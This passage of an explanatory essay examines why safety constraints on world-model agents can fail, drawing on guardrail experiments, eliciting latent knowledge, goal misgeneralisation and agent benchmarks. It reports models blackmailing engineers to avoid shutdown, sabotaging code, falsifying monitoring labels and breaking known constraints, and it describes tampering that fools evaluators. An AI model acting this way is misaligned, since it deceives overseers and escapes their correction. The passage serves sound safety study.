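In another test, the researchers replaced the explanation that accompanies each verdict with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, to 88.6, but its completion score fell by 10.5 points, to 71.9. The forecasts still determined which actions the guardrail blocked, but Qwen didn't need the explanations to avoid violations. It probably completed less because it had more trouble finding acceptable alternatives without them.

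GLM responded in much the same way, but Gemini became less safe and completed fewer tasks when its explanations were irrelevant. Gemini was also the agent that gained from the sandbox, which suggests that it made more use of the feedback's content. A better forecast may therefore help some agents more than others.

### Weak warnings of later harm

The learned forecasts were least reliable for harm several actions away. Seven predictors received the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, then classified whether that action or a particular later one would be risky. The later action was up to six actions ahead in the office and up to three in the household.

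Many predictors had high accuracy but low recall, the share of risky actions that a predictor identifies. If five of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that labels all 100 safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. For several predictors, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate digital environments, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly.

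Later risks are hard to predict partly because they depend on what the agent does in the meantime. The predictor has to forecast the agent's choices as well as their effects, and the recording contains only one of the ways the run could have continued. The predictor can therefore miss a risk in this test even if it understands how the environment works.

Xiong and colleagues' guardrail was also least effective early in a run, when warnings are most useful because the agent still has more ways to avoid the harm. When the guardrail was given only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of the attacks or unsafe tasks ended in a violation, compared with 17.5% when it was given half of the run and 7.2% when it was given all of it.

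### Predicting what a script will do

Even the immediate effect of an action can be hard to predict. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, two language models trained to simulate a computer terminal, where users type commands as text. They had another language model write 700 short scripts, designed to be difficult, and compared the two models' predictions with the results of running the scripts.

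Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output of 48% of the scripts, and Code World Model predicted 23%. Both did better on the exit code, a number that shows whether a script ended normally, with 91% and 77% correct. Qwen-AgentWorld did worst on scripts that depend on things outside the script, such as the state of a network, and got the exact output wrong for 95% of them.

Other errors involved chance, unfamiliar software versions, long calculations and very long outputs. Some would remain even with a much better model. A model can't determine the current state of a particular computer unless its input includes that information, and no program can correctly predict the running time of every other program.

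The models' predictions also tended to be too optimistic. When a script ended normally, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code 97% of the time. It was right for only four of the 13 scripts that ended in an error, and for about half of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. In another test, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. Such errors are particularly serious for a guardrail, because it is more likely to approve an action if it wrongly predicts that the action will go well.

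The test behind the 95% failure rate counted an output as wrong if it differed in any detail, and many such differences have nothing to do with safety. The rate therefore doesn't mean that a guardrail would miss 95% of dangerous actions. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases, since an attacker needs to find only one script that the model gets wrong. The failure rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

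The models did better on some scripts designed to mislead them. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the output of 96% of scripts that contained misleading instructions addressed to the model, and 91% of scripts whose names or structure suggested they did something else.

### Correct forecasts and unsafe decisions

An accurate forecast does not always lead to a safe decision. In one of the household runs, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The world model predicted the danger, and the guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. But the simulated strip couldn't be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast still included the live strip, but it now described the danger as manageable with careful pouring and rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water, and the run failed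 its safety check.

Agents can also treat a favourable forecast as permission. In an office run where advice was optional, an agent prepared a compliance report and then asked for a forecast. The predictor found no personal data in the report and put the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases, which the forecast had missed. In another run, the agent also treated a zero-risk forecast as permission, and no violation followed.

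Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed prediction error by giving an exact copy of the environment to nine models that process images and text. These agents could choose whether to try out actions in the copy before taking them. The four tasks included moving objects with a robot arm and crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

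On average over the four tasks, six of the nine models did worse with the simulator than without it, one did the same, and two did slightly better. GPT-5, one of the two that improved, raised its success rate on the frozen lake from 77% to 89%, but an agent that tested each step in an exact copy of the lake could avoid every hole.

Some models seldom used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smallest open model tested, used it in under 7% of its runs. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of its runs and did worse than when it had no simulator. Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, misread the result or kept making new plans without acting on them. Requiring them to use the simulator reduced their success further.

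These experiments measured task success, and in most of the tasks, failing caused no harm that a constraint would forbid. The agents were also older than those in the office and household tests, but the newer agents used optional forecasts rarely or ineffectively too.

Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should compare several possible actions in the simulator instead of seeking confirmation for one. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 examples of correct simulator use. The model then used the simulator more often, and its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 45% to 48%. But its accuracy fell slightly on a visual reasoning test that was not part of its training.

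## What the constraint refers to

Suppose the delivery robot's world model predicts everything correctly, and code blocks any plan that fails the safety check. The robot can still be unsafe, because a plan can pass the designers' test for "do not hit people" and still cause the harm they wanted to prevent.

### Harms that no constraint mentions

The robot plans to wait for a customer on a narrow pavement. Its model correctly predicts that a man in a wheelchair will have to go round it in the road. The constraint covers only contact with the robot, so it permits the plan. With a cruder model, the robot would have missed the detour but parked in the same place.

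Designers can add the missing constraint only if the model predicts the relevant fact, and some models predict only what their task requires. MuZero, an example in the survey of safe world models by Wang and colleagues, is a game-playing system that predicts rewards, values and promising moves without reconstructing what it observes. A delivery robot with a model like this might predict that parking there causes no delay but predict nothing about the wheelchair that a new constraint could refer to.

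Better prediction can make a harm that the constraint omits more common. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 routes, and 1% of them force people into the road. These harmful routes average 10 seconds faster than the others because the robot gives way less. Within each group, travel times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the route that looks fastest is harmful about 7.5% of the time. With perfect predictions, it is harmful about 15% of the time, because the planner is better at finding the routes that are actually fast. If the harmful routes were no faster than the others, the robot would choose a harmful one 1% of the time with either model, and if they were slower, better predictions would make the harm rarer.

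### The nearest plan that the rules allow

Once designers notice a harm, they can add a rule against it. The planner then picks the best of the remaining plans, which may cause much the same harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Suppose the robot has a crude model in which pedestrians walk straight on whatever the robot does. A plan to drive at somebody then fails the check, because the model predicts a collision. A better model correctly predicts that she will jump aside, so the plan passes and saves a few seconds. Each improvement in the model can open another loophole:

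| What the improved model predicts | Fastest plan that now passes | Rule the designers add |
|---|---|---|
| People jump aside for a cart that heads straight at them | Drive at people | Never head towards anyone within three metres |
| People move over when a horn sounds behind them | Sound the horn | No horn except in an emergency |
| People back away from a machine that seems out of control | Swerve from side to side | No unnecessary swerving |
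| People cross the road if the pavement looks blocked | Block the pavement, wait until it empties, then drive on | No stopping across the pavement |

The robot's predictions are all correct, and it never hits anyone. The designers want it to stop forcing people out of its way, but each rule covers only one method of forcing them.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a more extreme example, an AI system whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug they haven't penalized, then to paying people to administer heroin. After some patches it goes back to harmless work, until a further gain in intelligence gives it another harmful option. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence of how a more capable version will behave.

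The argument applies only if the agent searches for plans, there are too many possible plans for the designers to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can check every way of clearing a pavement, for example. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a rule against playing in the centre works as intended, because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose.

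Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. The robot might be allowed only to wait, follow at walking pace, or overtake with a metre to spare. Better predictions would then help it choose among these manoeuvres without adding new ones. But it would get stuck in any situation its designers had not thought of.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that sensible developers would not build a system that maximises a goal subject to a growing list of penalties, so the problem is a reason to choose another design. The reply is that the alternatives, once specified in detail, would probably also search a rich space of options. Either way, the problem still applies to a consequence-checking agent, because by definition it looks for the best plan that its written constraints allow.

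Another proposal is to have the agent learn the missing rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an agent given enough example patches could infer a very different one, such as a ban on imprisoning small children, without just learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples. A comment there mentions a real case of repeated patching, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame and, when the rules changed, found similar strategies that were still legal.

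### A safe picture of an unsafe event

The designers might test the constraint on predicted camera images, since people can label images. They could train a classifier on thousands of labelled images to recognise contact between the robot and a person. But a plan would then pass if the robot hit somebody while its camera was pointing away or covered by a plastic bag. The model predicts the image correctly in these cases, so this is not model exploitation, which requires a prediction error.

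*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to illustrate the problem. The building protects a diamond, and an AI system operates its locks and machines. A predictor takes images from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that the second model scores highly. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

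To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the hacking. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such information. The obvious method is to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

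Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera images, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both. It also has an advantage in training if the people labelling the videos make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes.

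A stronger predictor may make the problem harder. It lets the planner find forms of tampering that nobody could recognise, so people can't supply correct labels for them. It can also make the honest reporter more complicated. Let $S$ be the complexity of the human simulator and $T(n)$ that of the direct translator for a predictor of size $n$. Training that penalises complexity favours the honest reporter only while

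$$T(n) < S.$$

$S$ depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but $T(n)$ may keep rising. Finding the diamond is simple if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but the translation has more steps if it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields.

A penalty on computing time might work better, because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising but don't prove that it works. They also consider having AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned. But training might find useful patterns faster than anyone could explain them, and the best predictor might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond.

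They are looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal that could conceivably fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that honest reporting could become harder as predictors improve, but not how likely this is.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of the argument for agents that would act optimally under any change to their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, the agent may still end up simulating it, provided that the training method does not favor some equally capable agents over others. More capability does not solve either problem. But in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers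 are also true, so better knowledge makes honesty more valuable once designers have achieved it.

The second theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from language models' internal activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. Its own method trains a second persona within the model to report what the model represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a model examples of oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will behave in deployment as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

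### A constraint tied to concepts that change

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost, which includes an agent's hard-wired safety terms, to stay fixed while the world model learns. Steve Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes thinks the first group could lead a capable agent to resist human control, for example to make sure nobody stops it from recharging. He says the paper describes the social drives too vaguely for anyone to build them.

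He therefore reconstructs one way to build them. People rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. An agent could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it.

Byrnes identifies two places where this design must handle unfamiliar situations. The frozen network has to rate events unlike its training examples, and the critic, which estimates future costs, has to predict those ratings for new plans. A more accurate critic fixes only the second problem. It could make the first worse, because the planner would more reliably find events that the frozen network rates wrongly.

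A commenter replied that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's latent state instead of raw video. Byrnes granted that this might reduce the first problem, but said that people would then have to label internal states they can't interpret, and that those states would change as the model learned. He asked how a fixed cost could keep evaluating them correctly.

The difficulty arises even if the model's predictions stay the same. Let $z$ be the robot's latent state, and suppose the constraint requires

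$$w \cdot z \ge 1,$$

where $w \cdot z$ happens to equal the distance in metres to the nearest person. Retraining could produce a model with latent state $Rz$, where $R$ rotates the space, and adjust the rest of the network so that every prediction is unchanged. The frozen constraint now computes $w \cdot Rz$, which might be the distance to the nearest lamp post. A test of predictive accuracy would not detect this.

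Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's changes enough for the other modules, and people's understanding of them, to keep up. Its most abstract concepts might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. Designers could do this, but they would lose much of the benefit of a model that keeps learning.

Experiments with language models suggest that ordinary updates cause less drastic changes than an arbitrary rotation would. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, still works in the model's successors after being trained to recognise unsafe requests in the original. In eight successors of four models, the direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes still ranked requests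 about as well as before. All the successors came from further training of the same base models, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

A constraint with a fixed limit can fail even when the model behind it ranks cases correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. In 18 tests, the share flagged at least doubled in ten, making the guardrail too cautious, and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though the probe's ability to rank prompts hardly changed. In nine of the tests, the researchers reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, and the rate returned to its target each time. Designers can therefore fix this problem if they check for it after each update.

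Concepts can also shift without retraining. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the model Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to claim that it was conscious, or that it was a god. The direction reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so that false answers looked true, but it mostly held for basic science questions. A constraint tied to such a direction could therefore fail on the topic being discussed while passing a routine test on general facts. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story, and the researchers suggest that the model may be adapting to a role.

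### Concepts that a constraint can point to

A model's knowledge can also help the designers. A model that predicts how people react to a speeding cart may have to represent their fear. The designers could then replace their list of rules with a constraint against frightening people. This wouldn't work with a model that predicts only positions, because nothing in it would represent fear for the constraint to refer to.

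Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but use different internal variables to explain how these are related. A variable $\Lambda$ in the first model is certain to be a function of the second model's variables, whatever they are, only if it meets two conditions:

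$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition means that $\Lambda$ explains everything the two sets of observations have in common. The second means that we can work out $\Lambda$ from either set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. We can measure it from any large portion of the gas, and once we know it, observing one portion gives us no more information about another.

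The second condition is necessary because the other model might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its explanation. A concept that translates into every possible model must therefore be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. A pedestrian's position may come close to meeting this requirement, since the robot's camera and its laser sensor can each reveal it. Whether she is frightened may show only in her face, in which case that concept is not guaranteed to translate into every model.

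Concepts the theorem doesn't cover may still translate in practice. But even for the concepts it covers, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be as complicated as the one Christiano and colleagues worry about.

Researchers have also tested whether stronger models develop similar concepts. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that they converge on a shared representation of the world. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), part of the evidence disappeared when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for larger models scoring higher on similarity measures by chance. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed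 the evidence of wider agreement, so the question remains open. The difference between these two kinds of agreement matters for a constraint because models might agree that a shove resembles a punch without agreeing where harmless contact ends.

More direct evidence comes from *SharedSAE* (2026), which describes a single dictionary of internal features for four language models. One label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features examined. Strengthening the same feature also moved every model towards the same concept. The paper cautions that the models may still use a shared feature differently when they make predictions.

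Some of these concepts match human ones more closely as models grow, but others do not. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models matched people better on most aspects of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy. This is unfortunate for safety, because constraints against harm depend on what is alive and how it feels. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that positive and negative emotions formed clearly separate clusters only in models with more than 3,000 internal dimensions. The two results are compatible, because a model can distinguish joy from fear without representing either as people do.

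Other results suggest that designers can't rely on model size alone. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), models matched human concepts better for concrete, typical things than for words with several meanings, and "harm" is not concrete. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026) measured how much 16 language models' representations of facts changed when researchers elicited the facts in different ways. Larger or more accurate models were not consistently more stable.

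Nearly all this evidence comes from language models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for world models.

### Weighing several readings

An agent need not assume that it has understood its constraint correctly. It could give probabilities to several readings, much as Bengio's guardrail gives probabilities to theories about the world. Suppose the delivery robot considers driving at the woman with the pushchair so that she jumps aside:

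| Reading of "do not hit people" | Probability that the designers meant it | Risk that the plan breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot must not touch anyone | 60% | 0% |
| Neither the robot nor anything it pushes may touch anyone | 30% | 0% |
| The robot must not cause an injury in any way | 10% | 2% |

A robot that is certain of the first reading accepts the plan, but one that weighs all three readings rejects it, because the risk averaged over them is 0.2%, far above a threshold of one in a million.

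The robot can also learn which reading is right. Suppose reviewers would reject this plan 95% of the time if they meant the third reading, and 1% of the time otherwise. One rejection then raises the probability of the third reading from 10% to about 91%. The robot would also become less likely to startle people with its horn, even without a separate rule against it. A better model helps the robot predict both which plans cause injuries and what reviewers would say under each reading.

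The method works only if the intended reading is on the list. The robot can't learn what its designers meant by observing the street, so it has to learn this from people. Their answers may also fit a reading such as "do nothing that reviewers would object to on video", which permits a collision out of the camera's view, as the human simulator would. A cautious robot could obey both readings until a case arose where they differed, but every reading it keeps rules out more plans. On a crowded pavement, almost any movement breaks some possible reading of the rule.

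## When abilities carry over to new situations and constraints do not

The consequence-checking agents described so far use a separate step to test every plan against a written constraint. Many agents have no such step. If a language-model agent refuses to forge a document, it usually does so because its developers trained it to refuse, and nothing in the surrounding code would stop the forgery. The agent learned its constraint from a limited set of examples, so the constraint may not hold in situations unlike them.

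Suppose the designers of the delivery robot remove the safety check and instead train the robot by trial and error in a simulator, subtracting points whenever it touches a person. All the simulated people are standing or walking, so the robot learns to steer round upright figures, which in the simulator is the same as steering round people. It also learns that low, soft objects such as rubbish bags give way when it pushes them. When it meets a man who has fallen over on a real pavement, it correctly predicts that it can push past him and does so.

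### Why reality might correct only the predictions

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts failures of this kind on a much larger scale. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its designers wanted.

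Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the main reason in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). When an agent has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training can use the error to correct the belief. A goal that matches the designers' goal in the training cases but differs from it elsewhere gets no such correction. If the robot wrongly predicts that a concrete bollard will give way, its wheels stall and its sensors record the error. But if it pushes the fallen man aside exactly as predicted, there is no prediction error, so it can learn that it did wrong only if somebody records the push as a violation.

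Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Training on almost any of them therefore tends to make a system generally competent, but doesn't determine what the system will use that competence for. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants and produced people who enjoy food and sex. When those people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

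Soares also argues that growing ability works against constraints in particular. He imagines a company that trains an AI system in Minecraft to let certain characters switch it off and not to strip-mine the landscape. The training seems to work. But a system that is switched off can't achieve its goals, whatever they are, so Soares expects a more capable system to start avoiding shutdown. This claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's point about feedback, and it also assumes that the system has lasting goals and works out what would help it achieve them. The robot that pushes the fallen man has no such goals and fails because its constraint was too narrow.

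Violations can increase even if the constraint improves. Suppose an agent faces 100 unfamiliar situations in which breaking the constraint would help with the task. It is able to carry out the forbidden plan in 20 of them, and its constraint fails 30% of the time, independently of its ability, so there are six violations. If a better world model lets it carry out the plan in 80, the constraint's failure rate has to fall to 7.5% to keep violations at six. If the rate falls only to 15%, there are 12.

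### Why values might carry over further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), mainly because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* illustrates this with a person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An agent that has learned what people object to could likewise judge plans far beyond anything in its training.

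Millidge also points out that people write about right and wrong all the time, so a language model learns a lot about human values by learning to predict text. Developers can often build a reward model, the component that scores a system's behaviour during training, by adding a small network to a large language model. An agent that is unsure whether an outcome is acceptable can also assume that it isn't, but it can't handle uncertain predictions this way because it needs accurate predictions to achieve anything.

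If Millidge is right, a better world model makes the agent safer partly because it includes people and what they want. Some of this is hard to dispute, because current language models can explain why somebody shouldn't push a fallen man aside with a cart, even though probably few of their training examples described that exact case.

But the comparison between judging and doing holds only for outcomes that the judge can see and understand. The judge would miss a robot hitting somebody outside the camera's view. An agent can respond to uncertainty with caution only if it detects that uncertainty. A robot that has learned to avoid upright figures may register no uncertainty about a man on the ground.

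The larger gap in the argument is that an agent can know what people value without acting on it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which takes Soares's side, grants that the main obstacle isn't AI systems ending up mistaken about what their supervisors want. So Millidge could be right that knowledge of human values carries over to new situations, and an agent's behaviour in those situations could still depend on something else it learned in training.

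### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues something other than the goal its designers rewarded.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

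The difference comes from what varied in training. The obstacles changed from level to level, so an agent that memorised a series of jumps would soon have died. The position of the coin never changed. Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. For every run $\tau$ through the training levels,

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau).$$

An agent that pursued the coin therefore scored the same as one that pursued the right-hand end, and more training on such levels could not distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues think the agent learned to move right because this was easier to learn than seeking the coin.

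The agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere if its position in training varied within the last fifth of the level. But in a similar game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a much larger area before the mouse stopped heading for the usual corner. Designers can't easily know in advance how much variety is enough, or which features of their examples need to vary.

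The experiment also shows that a designer who inspects only an agent's internal evaluations can mispredict what it will do. These agents had a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and it gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an agent acting on those values should have stopped beside it. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

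CoinRun supports Yudkowsky's point about feedback, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in current systems. The agents were small networks that learned from images of one game and had learned nothing about what people want from a coin. Missing a coin also doesn't break a constraint. Still, the robot's simulator has the same flaw as CoinRun's training levels. Everyone in the simulator is upright, so the robot earns the same score whether it learns to avoid people or upright figures.

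### Wider ability requires a better world model

The claim that a better world model reduces violations assumes that designers can improve the model without changing the rest of the agent. This may not be possible for an agent trained as a whole. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

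They consider a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can observe the state fully and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may be imperfect: it must achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability, where $\delta$ is now its failure rate. Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then an observer can work out an estimate $\hat p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

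$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the delivery robot is to get over a certain kerb at the first try. The observer offers it two goals, and it chooses between them with its first move. Both require it to try the kerb 100 times, but the first requires at most $k$ successes and the second requires more than $k$. The robot can't influence the result of a try, so all it can do is pick the likelier goal. For small $k$, a competent robot picks the second, and for large $k$ the first. If it switches at around $k = 70$, its chance of getting over the kerb is about 70%. The robot may never have represented this figure explicitly, but it needs the same information to choose well between the goals.

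If an agent has a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate of a true probability of 70% is off by at most about seven percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.7 percentage points. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose at random. When two goals are about equally likely to succeed, a randomising agent's choices may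 not reveal which one it prefers. But when one goal is much more likely to succeed, the agent has to pick it most of the time to keep its failure rate low, and those choices are enough to recover the model.

The result has two important limits. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate results need not have learned any model that an observer could recover. The bound is also weak for rare events. If a child runs out from behind a van once in 10,000 passes, the error for the agent with 101 sub-goals can be 0.15 percentage points, which is 15 times the true probability. Even with 10,001 sub-goals, the bound still allows a model in which the child never appears. A broadly capable agent must therefore know how its world usually works, but it can still be ignorant of the rare events that matter for safety.

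The converse of the theorem does not hold, because an agent could have an excellent model and still plan badly. But an accurate model helps an agent plan for any well-defined objective, so in practice better prediction often lets an agent do more. Better prediction helps the CoinRun agent reach the end of the level as much as it would help an agent whose goal was the coin.

Richens and colleagues think their result is useful for safety. If designers can extract a world model from a trained agent, they could use it to check the agent's plans, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. This would give the agent the consequence check it lacked, but the designers would still have to write the constraint that the check applies.

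### Agents that break rules they know

The CoinRun agents may never have represented the coin as the goal of the game. Language-model agents usually do represent what a rule means, so researchers can test whether these agents follow a constraint separately from whether they represent it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 tasks, each with a performance target that the agent could do better on by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each task, the instructions demanded the result. In the other, the target only created an incentive, so obedience could not explain a violation. The models broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, and nine of the 12 did so in 30% to 50%.

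When the researchers asked the same models to assess the actions separately, the models often recognised them as unethical. Their judgement carried over to the new situation, but they did not act on it as agents. Millidge's argument leaves out this pattern. Similarly, the agents with predictive guardrails sometimes went ahead after receiving a correct warning.

Stronger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the most capable models in the test, but Gemini had the highest violation rate and Claude had the lowest. Since their abilities are roughly similar, a better understanding of the world is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Their training is a likelier explanation. A weak model may also have a low violation rate only because it lacks the skill to falsify a record convincingly.

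These models are now about a year old, but the problem persists. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, describes four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI systems and coached whistleblowers. The case studies do not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

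Anthropic has directly tested what makes a learned constraint carry over to new situations. Its earlier experiments placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal or avoid being shut down by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, and several models did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used these dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* to compare kinds of training.

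They think the Claude 4 models misbehaved mainly because of a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model could not use tools. This was enough while people mostly used the models for conversation. When a model could act by itself, it tended to fall back on what it had learned before its safety training, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The model's constraint was partly tied to the character it had learned to play, similar to how the CoinRun agent's goal was tied to a direction.

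The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of them, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these. They then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in the original tests:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
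| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the model was trained on the same kind of situation and the same good behaviour. The main difference is that the responses in the third row more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just declining the chance to misbehave. In the last row, the model advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, rather than facing a dilemma itself. This training was much less like the test, yet it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test.

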